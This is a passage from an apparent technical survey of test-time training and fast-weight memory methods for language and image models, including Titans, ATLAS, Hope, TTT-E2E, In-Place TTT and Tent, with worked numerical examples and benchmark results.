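Averaging severely damaged E²-TTT, but it can't be the whole reason for LaCT's failures, because LaCT also averages and still found every key at 2,000 tokens. The averaged version of E²-TTT had slightly better perplexity on a standard test than the full version, 15.6 against 15.8, so measuring perplexity alone would not have revealed the fault.

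The step sizes matter most. When the team kept the same step sizes but shuffled them among the tokens of a text, the score at 16,000 tokens fell from 93.6 to 6.0 per cent. The outer loop had evidently trained the layer to identify which tokens should get a large update.

E²-TTT is far from a complete solution. When the hidden item was a number instead of a pass key, it scored 40.6 per cent at 8,000 tokens and 6.0 at 16,000. On LongBench, a collection of tasks with long documents, it averaged 14.1 per cent, which is still poor, though LaCT averaged only 7.7. Training was 3 to 16 per cent slower than with LaCT, depending on the size and version of the model. For one short text, E²-TTT took about 34 milliseconds to generate each token, compared with 15 for a transformer. With eight texts of 16,000 tokens each, it still took 34 milliseconds, while the transformer took 60.

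### Holding the fast weights near an anchor

A long input needs many updates, and each can overwrite what earlier ones stored. Ma, Yu and colleagues ran into this problem while reconstructing moving scenes from video (*Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training*, 2026). They note that users typically feed LaCT the whole input as a single chunk, which avoids repeated updates but uses more memory as the input grows.

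Their remedy comes from research on catastrophic forgetting, where a method called elastic weight consolidation protects the weights that mattered for an old task while a network learns a new one. After each update, the layer pulls its weights part of the way back towards a reference set, the anchor:

$$W \leftarrow W' - \lambda F\,(W' - A)$$

$W'$ stands for the weights just after the update and $A$ for the anchor. $F$ is an estimate of each weight's importance, based on how much recent updates have changed it, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the pull toward the anchor. If an update takes a weight to 3, its anchor is 2, and $\lambda F$ is 0.2, the weight ends at 2.8. The anchor is a running average of past fast weights, so it moves too.

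Ma and colleagues tested small models on 32 video frames in four chunks and scored the pictures by peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure in decibels where higher is better. Plain LaCT scored 26.9, and the elastic version, which uses a moving average as its anchor, scored about 30, or roughly half the squared error. An anchor that jumped to the latest weights at every chunk brought almost no gain, and one that never moved scored 28.3. Plain LaCT did slightly worse with one chunk, at 26.0, so repeated updates were not harmful in themselves in this test.

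The update schedule also has to match the one used in training. A model trained with one chunk and run with four scored only 22.0. An operator could therefore get much worse results from the same released file by changing how often the model updates itself.

The elastic version also needs its anchor and importance estimates cleared at the end of a session, since both build up as the model reads. When the model processes several scenes in a batch, it averages their importance estimates, so one scene can affect how strongly the layer pulls back the weights it is using for another. Batching had a negligible effect on quality, which was 29.93 decibels for batches of 16 and 29.92 for single scenes. But if a provider batched different customers' inputs in this way, one customer's data could slightly alter another's results while both sessions were running, and a reset afterwards would not prevent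 this.

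## How does a neural long-term memory decide what to keep?

The basic TTT layer has no gate for clearing out old contents. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) includes one in its neural memory, a small network that, like the inner model of TTT-MLP, updates its weights as it processes input. The paper bases the memory's rule for what to keep on the observation that people remember surprising events best.

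### Surprise, momentum and decay

The keys, the values and the squared-error loss $\ell$ work as in a TTT layer, with the memory $M$ as the inner model. Titans measures surprise by the gradient of this loss on the new token. The gradient is close to zero when the memory already returns nearly the right value, so the weights hardly change, whereas they change a lot when the memory is badly wrong.

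Surprise alone has a weakness. A few large updates can bring the gradient close to zero, and the memory may then miss what follows, even if it belongs to the same important passage. The team therefore added momentum, a fading total of recent updates, along with a forgetting gate like the one in Gated DeltaNet:

$$S_t = \mu_t S_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla \ell(M_{t-1}; x_t)$$

$$M_t = (1 - \delta_t)\, M_{t-1} + S_t$$

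$S$ is the momentum, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\mu$ is the share of the old momentum that survives, and $\delta$ is the share of the memory that the gate erases. The slow weights calculate $\eta$, $\mu$, and $\delta$ from the current token, so the network can drop its momentum when the subject changes. Developers also use momentum and this kind of decay in ordinary training.

Suppose the memory is a row of two weights, $(0, 4)$, with $\eta$ still at 0.25, $\mu$ at 0.5 and $\delta$ at 0.1. The first token has the key $(1, 0)$ and the value 10, and it is surprising because the memory returns 0 for that key. Two ordinary tokens follow, both with the key $(0, 1)$ and the value 4.

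| Token | Memory returns | Value wanted | Momentum | Memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | 0 | 10 | (5, 0) | (5, 3.6) |
| Ordinary | 3.6 | 4 | (2.5, 0.2) | (7, 3.44) |
| Ordinary | 3.44 | 4 | (1.25, 0.38) | (7.55, 3.48) |

Momentum raises the reading for the surprising token's key from 5 to 7.55 after the token has passed. Without momentum, the reading would have fallen to 4.05. If more ordinary tokens follow, decay outweighs momentum, and 20 tokens later the reading is about 1.1.

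In this example, momentum only keeps storing the surprising token and does not strengthen the memory of the ordinary tokens. This does not quite match the analogy Behrouz and colleagues use, in which a startling moment can make a person remember everything that happened around it. In a memory with several layers, different keys share weights in more complicated ways, so the effect on neighbouring tokens is harder to predict.

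### Three parts and three ways to join them

A Titans model combines the neural memory with attention and persistent tokens. The attention covers a short window and handles recent text exactly. The persistent tokens are vectors learned in training that go in front of every input and are meant to hold knowledge about the task.

The team tried three arrangements:

- **Memory as context.** The model cuts the text into segments. Before processing a segment, it queries the memory and puts the results, together with the persistent tokens, in front of the segment. Attention runs over all of this, and its output then updates the memory.
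- **Memory as gate.** Attention and the memory process the input side by side, and a gate combines their outputs.
- **Memory as layer.** The memory processes the input first and passes its output to the attention layer. Most earlier hybrids of recurrent layers and attention work this way.

In all three, the memory's weights and momentum change during use, and attention keeps its usual KV cache. The persistent tokens stay fixed, as do the matrices that produce keys, values and queries and the weights that calculate $\eta$, $\mu$ and $\delta$. The memory's contents depend on the text, but training has already set the rule for choosing them.

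To keep one session from affecting the next, an operator needs to clear the momentum as well as the memory. If the operator reset only the memory after the three tokens in the table, leftover momentum could still add as much as $(1.25, 0.38)$ to the memory in the next session's first update.

### What Titans achieved, and what others could reproduce

Behrouz and colleagues trained models with 170 to 760 million parameters on stretches of 4,000 tokens, then hid a single item in texts of up to 16,000 tokens. When the item was a number, the memory without attention retrieved it 80.2 per cent of the time in the longest texts, and the memory-as-context version 97.4 per cent. DeltaNet scored 5.4 per cent, TTT 4.4 and Mamba-2 zero.

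The decay gate, which lets the memory forget, mattered most. Removing it raised perplexity from 27.0 to 29.0 and cut accuracy on a long-text test from 92.7 to 85.6 per cent. Removing momentum hurt almost as much, while removing the persistent tokens left the long-text score nearly unchanged. Deeper memories, with up to four layers, had lower perplexity but trained more slowly. In Tang and colleagues' TTT layers, however, extra depth tended to make performance worse.

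The paper's best-known claim is that Titans can handle more than 2 million tokens, but its table of hidden-item tests stops at 16,000. For much longer texts, the team used BABILong, a benchmark in which a model has to combine facts scattered through a document. After further training for the benchmark, a small Titans model beat both GPT-4 and a Llama model that had about 70 times as many parameters and a search tool for finding relevant passages. However, *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) reports that Titans' performance on the same benchmark drops fast beyond 1 million tokens. This suggests that Titans can process 2 million tokens but does not handle that length well.

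The Titans team promised to release its code soon, but there was still no public version in October 2025. For *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) therefore built their own from the description and had to fill in several gaps. The Titans paper did not make clear whether the model should predict from every segment or only the last one, how to cut the attention output back to size after adding memories and persistent tokens, or whether a memory-as-context block was a whole model or a layer to stack. It also omitted details of the attention, such as the number of heads and how it tracks word order. The original team had not isolated the effect of updating the memory during use.

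The Rome group confirmed that the memory helps. The benefit was small when the models guessed masked words in news articles: accuracy was 5.51 per cent with the memory and 5.23 without it, while an ordinary transformer scored 5.58. The benefit was clearer when the models predicted which film a person would watch next. The memory raised the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right film always comes top, from 0.34 to 0.44, and an established recommender scored 0.45. Cutting the input into small segments was the main reason the rebuilt Titans did not always beat its rivals.

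Di Nepi and colleagues could not match the Titans paper's results in forecasting temperatures in electrical transformers. Their memory had a squared error of 0.49, compared with 0.42 in the paper. Part of the gap may come from the set-up, since the rival forecasting model they ran also had a higher error than the paper reported for it, 0.49 against 0.45. Limited hardware kept their inputs to between 128 and 512 tokens, so their work does not test the claim about inputs of millions of tokens.

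In their last experiment, the one most relevant to learning after release, they froze everything except the memory and let it keep updating on news articles for 50 passes. Accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place, then slowly got worse. Di Nepi and colleagues concluded that memory updates alone are not enough for meaningful learning at test time. They suspect that the frozen matrices keep producing keys and values that no longer suit the changed memory. The loss may be another reason, because it trains the memory to return stored values rather than to predict words. The experiment used a small model, and it does not contradict the evidence that Titans can recall something from earlier in the same text. But it does not support the idea that a Titans model would become more capable if its operator never reset it.

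### Learning from a window of tokens

Each Titans update uses the gradient from one new token, plus whatever momentum remains from earlier ones. Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, replaced this with an update on the last $c$ tokens together, which they call the Omega rule. The memory takes a step to reduce

$$\sum_{i=t-c+1}^{t} \gamma_i \,\lVert M(k_i) - v_i \rVert^2$$

The network calculates each $\gamma_i$ from the input as a number between 0 and 1, so it can leave an irrelevant token out of the sum. When the window is one token long and the update uses momentum, the rule becomes the Titans update.

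A window lets the layer correct earlier writes. The delta-rule example ended with $W = (3.8, -1.6)$, which returns 3.8 for the first key instead of 5. If the memory already returns the correct value for the next token, a delta-rule layer changes nothing. With a window of three tokens, the loss still includes the first pair, whose reading is now 1.2 too low. A full-strength step moves the matrix to $(5, -1.6)$. The first key then returns 5 again and the second returns 1.72 instead of 1, so the largest error shrinks from 1.2 to 0.72. Once a token leaves the window, the layer can no longer correct its reading this way. The layer also needs a small cache for the keys and values of the tokens in the window.

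ATLAS also adds products of each key's numbers to the key, so that $(a, b)$ becomes $(a, b, a^2, ab, b^2)$. This expands a key of 128 numbers to more than 8,000, which lets a matrix distinguish many more keys but makes the matrix larger. ATLAS replaces plain gradient descent with Muon, a method from ordinary training that evens out each update so that a few directions do not dominate it.

The improvement on standard benchmarks was small. With 1.3 billion parameters, ATLAS averaged 57.6 per cent and Titans 56.8. On BABILong the two scored about the same up to 1 million tokens, but at 10 million Titans' score dropped while ATLAS stayed above 80 per cent. ATLAS, too, was trained further for the benchmark. Behrouz and colleagues, who prefer to call the process memorization rather than training, credit the window, the larger keys and Muon together, so the result does not show how much the window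 contributed at that length.

### From two speeds to many

Titans and ATLAS clearly separate weights that change as the model reads from weights that never do. *Nested Learning*, by Behrouz and colleagues, treats these as two ends of a scale and assigns every part of a model an update frequency, the number of times it updates per unit of data. A transformer in use has only the two extremes. Attention has infinite frequency in this scheme because it computes each output afresh from all the stored tokens. The feedforward blocks, which sit between the attention layers and hold much of what the model learned in training, have a frequency of zero.

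Their continuum memory system fills in the middle of the scale. It replaces each feedforward block with several, and each updates on its own schedule. A block with chunk size $C$ keeps its weights $W$ unchanged for $C$ tokens, then updates them with the gradients from all of those tokens:

$$W \leftarrow W - \sum_{i=t-C+1}^{t} \eta_i \,\nabla L(W; x_i)$$

The loss $L$ can be next-token prediction, as in ordinary training. If one block overwrites something, another block that updates on a different schedule may still hold it.

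Suppose three blocks have chunk sizes of 16, 512 and 8,192 tokens. Over 100,000 tokens, they update 6,250, 195 and 12 times. A conversation of 5,000 tokens changes the first two but not the third. A tester who used only short prompts, and started each one from the released file, would never see the third block change.

The team's full design, called Hope, feeds the output of a modified Titans memory into this chain of blocks. In Titans, fixed slow weights produce the keys, the values, the learning rate and the rate of forgetting. In Hope, small memory networks produce them, and those networks also update as the model reads, using target values they generate themselves. The only projection that stays fixed is the matrix that produces queries. Hope's rule for choosing what to keep therefore changes with what it has read, although the outer loop still sets the starting values of all these networks.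 When the team held the part that produces values fixed, perplexity rose from 12.2 to 13.9. Removing the continuum memory system raised it less, to 13.0.

The model file of a Hope system is thus a starting point for almost everything that matters in the running model, and how much the two differ depends on how much text the model has processed. How long the changes last depends on how the blocks are arranged. In a nested arrangement, each block returns to a learned starting value when its stretch of text ends. The paper also describes blocks arranged in sequence and side by side, but specifies no such reset for either.

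### What Hope's experiments show about lasting learning

Developers can add this kind of updating to an existing model. Behrouz and colleagues took Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, let their feedforward blocks update at different speeds, and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The models then sorted texts, such as questions from bank customers, into categories that arrived in stages. They did better than both the same models relying on in-context learning alone and models trained with elastic weight consolidation.

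In another test, a model had to learn Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with very few speakers, from material in its context and then translate both into English. When it studied one language after the other, its scores with ordinary in-context learning fell almost to what it could achieve from its original training alone. Hope, with three extra levels of memory, nearly matched the scores that in-context learning had reached when the model studied each language separately. This is the paper's best evidence that updating memory at several speeds can keep new material from overwriting what was learned earlier.

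Hope also kept its performance on BABILong up to 10 million tokens. It needed further training on the benchmark, and the team warns that Hope and the other small models can do much worse without it. A transformer still did much better at exact retrieval. In a harder version of the hidden-item test, with several similar items in 16,000 tokens, the transformer scored 61.4 per cent, Hope 14.8 and Titans 8.2.

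Behrouz and colleagues write that a system like theirs has no clear border between training and test time, only periods when it is receiving input and periods when it is not. This follows from how they define learning, but their experiments are much narrower. Each one tests a model on a long text or a short series of tasks. They report no test in which a model goes through many unrelated sessions and then has to recall the earliest, or show that it kept its general abilities after long use. They also write that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved", because a network of limited size has to lose some information to make room for more. The brain makes memories permanent in two stages, first soon after an experience and later by replaying it, often during sleep. This process inspired their work, but Hope imitates only the first stage.

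## What happens when a model updates its ordinary weights as it reads?

Hope still runs a separate memory network in front of its feedforward blocks. A model can do without one by predicting each token of the text it is reading and using its errors to train its own feedforward layers (often called MLPs, for multi-layer perceptrons), much as developers train them before release. The weights that change are then the same kind that hold the model's general knowledge. An operator who saved the model halfway through a text would have a file in the same format as the released one, but with different values for those weights.

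### Dynamic evaluation

Tomas Mikolov and colleagues proposed the idea for recurrent networks in 2010, and it became known as dynamic evaluation. Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, developed it further. Their model predicts a segment of five words, takes one gradient step on the loss, and moves on to the next segment. It always predicts a segment before training on it, so it never sees the answers in advance. The update also pulls the weights $\theta$ part of the way back to their trained values $\theta_g$, so the effect of each segment fades:

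$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta) + \lambda\,(\theta_g - \theta)$$

Updating the weights during reading cut a strong recurrent network's perplexity on a collection of Wikipedia articles from 66.1 to 44.3. In another test, a model trained mostly on English read 10,000 characters of Spanish and then continued the text. It soon switched back to English when its weights were fixed, but when it kept updating them, including on its own output, it went on producing Spanish words and made-up words that looked Spanish.

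Updating every weight takes a lot of memory when a server handles many texts at once, because each text needs its own copy of the model. Krause and colleagues also tried updating only a small added matrix, with 0.5 per cent as many weights as the model, and kept about two thirds of the improvement on one benchmark. *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019) later applied dynamic evaluation to pretrained transformers.

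### Preparing the weights to be updated

In dynamic evaluation, developers train the starting weights as if they would never change. But the best weights to start from can be quite different from the best weights to leave fixed, as the one-weight model shows. Suppose the model will be given one of two texts. In text A the input is 3 and the correct answer is 6, so the ideal weight is 2. In text B the input is 1 and the correct answer is 0, so the ideal weight is 0. Ordinary training minimizes the total loss over both texts and settles on 1.8. Now suppose the model takes one gradient step on whichever text it is given, with a learning rate of 0.05, and only the loss after that step counts. The best starting weight is then 0.2, because one step corrects nearly all of the error on text A but little of the error on text B.

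| Starting weight | Total loss without the step | Total loss after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.63 |
| 0.2 | 29.2 | 0.32 |

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, introduced TTT-E2E, which adds an outer loop that trains the starting weights to keep the model's loss low while it updates. In a small transformer with its attention removed, plain dynamic evaluation barely helped, but the version with the outer loop did almost as well as a transformer with attention.

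The full design starts from a transformer whose attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens. It reads in batches of $b = 1{,}000$ tokens. It predicts every token in a batch with the weights it had when the batch began, averages the losses $\ell_t$, and takes one step:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta \, \frac{1}{b} \sum_{t \in \text{batch } i} \nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

The model reads the next batch with $W_i$, and it takes about 128 steps over a text of 128,000 tokens. As in LaCT, attention has to cover the tokens that the weights have not yet been updated on, so the attention window must be at least as long as a batch.

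Only the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks change as the model reads. Letting the attention layers change as well made the outer loop unstable. In a model with 24 blocks, updating only the last one or three did not let it benefit from longer texts as a model with full attention does. Updating six did, and updating twelve worked about as well. Each of those last blocks has a second MLP that stays fixed as the model reads, to protect what the model learned in training. The team made all the MLPs narrower to keep the total parameter count the same. In the model with 760 million parameters, 88 million change during reading.

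TTT-E2E has a single loss at the end of the network, the same next-token loss as in ordinary training, whereas each TTT layer or Titans memory has its own loss.

When a model writes a long answer, it trains on its own output as well as on the user's text. Once it has generated enough tokens to fill a batch, it takes a gradient step on them and continues with the new weights.

### What TTT-E2E gains and what it loses

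On texts of 8,000 tokens, the 760-million-parameter transformer with only sliding-window attention had a loss of 2.827 (a perplexity of about 16.9). A version with a key-value memory, in the style of LaCT, had 2.818 (16.7), and TTT-E2E had 2.805 (16.5). The window covers the whole text at this length, so the first model is equivalent to one with full attention, and TTT-E2E did slightly better. The team also tested TTT-E2E with a batch as long as the text, so that no update came in time to affect the predictions. The loss was then 2.825, so the extra MLPs do not explain the gain.

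For longer texts, Tandon and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters on 164 billion tokens. As the context grew to 128,000 tokens, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet fell behind full attention, while TTT-E2E kept the same small lead over full attention. It also read a text of that length 2.7 times faster than full attention, because its work per token does not grow with the context. NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* (2026), a post by two members of the team, reports a 35-fold speedup at 2 million tokens. The paper measures loss only up to 128,000 tokens, so the speedup does not show how well TTT-E2E would predict at 2 million.

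Most of TTT-E2E's lead comes from the early part of each text, and the lead is already present in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that an ordinary model's weights have to suit every later point in a text, while TTT-E2E's starting weights have to suit only the first batch. Part of the gain therefore comes from the starting weights produced by the outer loop, not from updates made during reading.

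The model is very poor at exact recall. The table shows the percentage of pass keys that the 3-billion-parameter models found and the share of each text that still fits in the attention window.

| Text length | Share in window | Window only | TTT-E2E | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 16,000 | 50 | 50 | 46 | 100 |
| 32,000 | 25 | 26 | 24 | 100 |
| 64,000 | 12.5 | 13 | 13 | 100 |
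| 128,000 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 99 |

TTT-E2E's score is close to the share in the window at every length, so it apparently found the key only when attention could still reach it, and the updated weights added nothing. Yet the same updates improved its predictions of ordinary text, so the weights must hold something broader, such as the subject or the style. Tandon and colleagues say that compression drops details that seem irrelevant, as a pass key in the middle of a book does. The pass-key scores in *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* showed that other fast weights can do better. A tester who planted a code in a long text and later asked TTT-E2E for it would probably conclude that the model had kept nothing, although every batch had changed its weights.

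The other weakness is slow training on short texts. The outer loop needs gradients of gradients, which the fastest attention software does not support. Training took 3.4 times as long as with full attention on texts of 8,000 tokens. It was 1.2 times faster at 128,000 tokens, but developers do most of their training on short texts. Tandon and colleagues suggest avoiding most of the extra time by starting from a transformer that is already trained, though they had not tried this.

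### Fitting updates into a finished model

Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, do start from finished models, with a simpler update. An MLP in a modern transformer has three weight matrices. Two of them turn a token's vector into a longer list of numbers, $z$, and the third, the down-projection, turns that list back into a vector. In-Place TTT leaves the first two alone and changes the down-projection in every sixth layer. It treats $z$ as the key. The value $v$ comes from the vectors of nearby tokens, including later ones in the same chunk, so the write links a token to what follows it. After each chunk the layer adds the products to the matrix:

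$$W \leftarrow W + \eta \sum_{t \in \text{chunk}} v_t z_t^\top$$

This update is the additive write from linear attention, except that the matrix already contains what the model learned in training. Each update doesn't depend on what the matrix currently returns, so the software can calculate the updates for many chunks in parallel.

Because a sudden change could ruin a finished model, Feng and colleagues set the new parts that produce $v$ almost to zero, so the model starts out behaving as it did before. They then trained Qwen3-4B on another 35 billion tokens, and the updates gradually became useful. The layer returns to its trained matrix at the start of each new document.

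The comparison model had the same extra training without the updates. On RULER, a set of tasks that require finding and combining items in long texts, In-Place TTT raised the score from 74.3 to 78.7 per cent at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8 to 77.0 at 128,000. At 4,000 tokens the score fell by half a point. The gain at 64,000 tokens was 2.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.7 for Qwen3-14B.

It is unclear how much of this gain comes from information the model stores as it reads. For the Qwen3-4B tests, the team capped the size of each chunk's update at 0.00001, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Spread evenly over the millions of weights in one matrix, that is a few billionths per weight. Some of the gain may come from having trained with updates, as may some of TTT-E2E's lead in the first 1,000 tokens.

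### Choosing what to write

*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) keeps the fast weights in the same place but changes what they store. In its method, TTT-NTP, the value for each token comes from the same layer's hidden state at the next token. In-Place TTT builds its values from the tokens' input vectors, whereas a hidden state reflects everything the model has read up to that point.

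They also changed the way the model writes when it is in use. It reads the whole prompt with its trained weights, then calculates a single change $\Delta W$ for each adapted layer, fitted to all the keys and values together:

$$\min_{\Delta W} \; \sum_t \lVert v_t - (W + \Delta W)\, z_t \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \Delta W \rVert^2$$

The second term discourages large changes. If the matrix starts at zero and $\lambda$ is very small, the solution for the two keys from the delta-rule example is close to $(5, -2.5)$. A delta-rule layer could reach that matrix only by repeating its writes. To save time on long prompts, TTT-NTP fits only the last 8,192 tokens. It keeps the changed weights fixed while it generates its answer, so unlike TTT-E2E, it does not train on its own output. It then restores the original weights.

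The table gives average RULER scores over texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

| Model | As released | Extra training only | In-Place TTT | TTT-NTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8 | 49.9 | 51.8 | 59.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.6 | 62.9 | 62.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.6 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 71.4 |

In-Place TTT made all four models worse than their released versions, but each model had only 0.1 to 2 billion tokens of extra training, compared with 35 billion in Feng and colleagues' test. The extra training made the three larger models worse even without fast weights. Ouyang and colleagues attribute their method's lead to the choice of value. A separate comparison that varied only the value supports this, with a gap of about five points or more at every length. The way of writing to the weights also matters a great deal, as Llama's average fell to 12.6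 when they replaced the fitted change with a single additive write over the whole prompt.

On LongBench-v2, which asks multiple-choice questions about real long documents, TTT-NTP raised Llama's score from 25.6 to 31.2 per cent, or 12 more correct answers out of 215. The starting score was close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

*Select-TTT* (October 2026) found that In-Place TTT's gains nearly vanish on questions about long chat histories. The benchmark LongMemEval-S has 500 such questions, each with about 40 past sessions and 115,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B answered 33.4 per cent correctly without updates and 33.6 with them, while Qwen3-4B fell from 27.2 to 25.4. The problem was that the layer writes every chunk with equal strength, although only a few are relevant to the question. When the team used the answer key to find the chunks that contained the answer and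 strengthened their writes, Llama's score rose from 33.6 to 37.8. Strengthening the writes of irrelevant chunks instead lowered it to 29.6.

There is no answer key when the model is in use, so Select-TTT estimates relevance from the model itself. At each position in a chunk, it measures how much probability the model's output layer gives to the words of the user's question. It averages the highest tenth of these probabilities to score the chunk, then turns the chunk scores into multipliers for the learning rate. The multipliers cannot exceed 10 and average about 1, so a larger update for one chunk means smaller updates for others. This method raised Llama's score to 37.4 and Qwen's to 28.8. On LoCoMo, a second benchmark of long conversations, the models scored only about one point higher than their unmodified versions.

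The relevance estimate is rough. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, the top-ranked chunk contained part of the answer only 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for a standard measure of similarity. The question sets the strength of each write, so two users who give the model the same document but ask different questions end up with different weights.

### Training on its own output

A TTT-E2E model that generates a long text trains on its own output. Tandon and colleagues tested this briefly. Their 3-billion-parameter model read 8,000 tokens from a book and generated 8,000 more. The continuation was easier for a separate judge model to predict than one generated by a transformer with full attention, and roughly 20 samples looked reasonable to the team.

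Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026), in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, ran the process for 128,000 tokens. After reading 8,000 tokens of a book, the model generated 105 batches of about 1,000 tokens each. At intervals the team paused it, measured its loss on later passages of the same book, and restored its state so the measurement could not affect what followed. One version of the model kept the updates it made on generated text, while another discarded them.

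The two versions stayed close for about as long as the original test lasted. After that, the version that kept its updates got steadily worse. By the end, its loss on human writing had risen by 3.01 more than the other version's at 125 million parameters, 6.00 more at 760 million and 0.40 more at 3 billion. A rise of 3.01 multiplies perplexity by about 20, and a rise of 0.40 by about 1.5. The largest model worsened least, but three sizes are too few to show that the problem goes away with scale. The smallest model's generated text ended up almost entirely repetitive.

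The damage came mainly from a feedback loop, in which each update made the model slightly more repetitive and the model then trained on the more repetitive text it generated. Training on generated text did little harm in itself. When a frozen copy of the model generated the text and a second copy trained on it, over 98 per cent of the damage disappeared in the two smaller models.

Luo and colleagues then separated the effect of having degraded text in the attention window from the effect of training on it. They gave a saved sample of such text to a model that had not written it. When the model read the text without updating, its loss on real writing rose by 1.6, and updating on the text as well added another 2.3.

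Ordinary transformers have the same weakness. The team took Qwen3-4B, which had not been prepared for test-time updates, and trained its MLPs with Adam, a standard training method. At the higher of two learning rates, updates on its own output raised the loss by 1.23, while updates on real text lowered it by 0.17. At a learning rate ten times smaller, the harm from its own output was too small to distinguish from zero.

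Mixing in text from outside reduces the harm if it comes often enough. Replacing 33 of the 105 generated batches with real ones left 6 per cent of the harm when the real batches were evenly spaced, and about 60 per cent when they came in bursts. A conversation in which a person keeps writing long messages is therefore probably safer than an agent that works alone for hours, though the team did not test chat.

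In a test on a simulated shopping task, an agent that kept every update from its own actions succeeded 10.5 per cent of the time, compared with 16.0 per cent for one that kept none. A third version kept an update only if it did not reduce the agent's score on a set of check tasks. It kept 10 of 180 updates and succeeded 18.5 per cent of the time.

The same kind of check works for text. Before making an update permanent, the system compares the old and new weights on a separate passage of real writing and rejects the update if the loss goes up. This removed nearly all the harm in the two smaller models, mostly by preventing them from learning. In the smallest model, the check accepted only 22 of 936 updates, compared with 89 of 113 on a stream of real text. If the software reliably records which tokens the model generated, skipping updates on those tokens works slightly better.

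Luo and colleagues also tried resetting the fast weights after every eight batches. That removed 94 per cent of the damage but preserved only 44 per cent of what the model gained from training on real text.

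## What happens when adaptation continues from one input to the next?

The resets that Luo and colleagues tried discarded every update within eight batches. An operator could instead keep updates for a whole text, for as long as a customer has an account, or for as long as the model is in service. The table lists four update lifetimes and the methods that use each by default.

| Lifetime | The changes end when | Default for |
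|---|---|---|
| One sequence | the text or video ends | delta-rule layers, TTT layers, Titans, TTT-E2E |
| One task | the model has answered the question | training a language model on a single puzzle or document |
| One user | the provider deletes that user's changes | none of these methods |
| Whole deployment | the operator replaces the model | test-time adaptation of image classifiers |

None of these methods keeps separate changes for each user, but a provider could. A small added matrix like the one Krause and colleagues tried takes up little space, so a server could store one for each user and load it whenever that user came back.

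How long updates last often depends on the software around the network, which the operator controls, although the architecture affects which lifetimes are useful. A TTT layer starts each text from the same weights because the software resets them. An operator who deleted that instruction would get a longer-lived memory from the same model file. It might not work well, since the outer loop prepares the layer only for texts that begin from the trained starting weights. The Titans memory slowly got worse when Di Nepi and colleagues left it updating.

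### One network with two lifetimes

Researchers developed test-time adaptation largely for image classifiers, which make far more mistakes when pictures differ from their training data, for example because of fog or a dirty lens. Nobody labels the pictures a classifier receives in use, so it has to adapt without the right answers. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used a side task that needs no labels. The software rotates a picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network predicts the angle. Sun later led the work on TTT layers.

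The network's early layers feed two branches, one that names the object in a picture and one that predicts how far the picture has been rotated. Developers train both before release. When a new picture arrives, the software trains the early layers on the rotation task, using only that picture, and then runs the branch that names the object.

In the standard version, the software takes ten gradient steps on a picture, classifies it and throws the update away. In the online version, it takes one step on each picture and starts the next from the updated weights. Both versions use the same architecture and released weights, so the same network's updates can last for one picture or for the whole deployment.

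Keeping the updates helped a lot when all the pictures had the same type of corruption. On heavily corrupted pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the online version, which keeps its updates, more than tripled the accuracy for many types of corruption, and accuracy was still rising after 50,000 pictures. Keeping the updates added little on frames from many different videos, where a frozen network with the same training scored 42.4 per cent, the standard version 45.2 and the online version 45.4. The side task also has to suit the object. Accuracy on ships rose from 66.7 to 77.8 per cent, but accuracy on aeroplanes stayed at 70.2.

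On 13 of 15 types of corruption, the online version even beat a method that had access to all the test pictures during training. Sun and colleagues suggest that it had an advantage because it could forget how clean pictures look. Forgetting this does no harm as long as the model is not given clean pictures again.

### Training a model to be more certain

The rotation task requires developers to build a second branch before release. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, removed this requirement by training the model on its own uncertainty, so that an operator can adapt a classifier without changing how it was trained. Tent measures uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

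$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Entropy is zero when the model puts all the probability on one class, and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. Tent takes gradient steps to lower the entropy. It changes only the scales and shifts in the network's normalization layers, which make up less than 1 per cent of the parameters, and recalculates the average and spread of the signals in those layers for each batch. The model classifies a batch before the update, so each update affects only later batches. Wang and colleagues let the process continue for as long as pictures arrive.

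Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.6 to "cat" and 0.4 to "dog". The entropy is 0.67 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If an update moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.33 nats, whether or not the picture shows a cat. The ordinary loss depends on the right answer, so it falls if the picture shows a cat and rises if it shows a dog.

| Picture shows | Entropy before | Entropy after | Ordinary loss before | Ordinary loss after |
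|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| A dog | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 2.30 |

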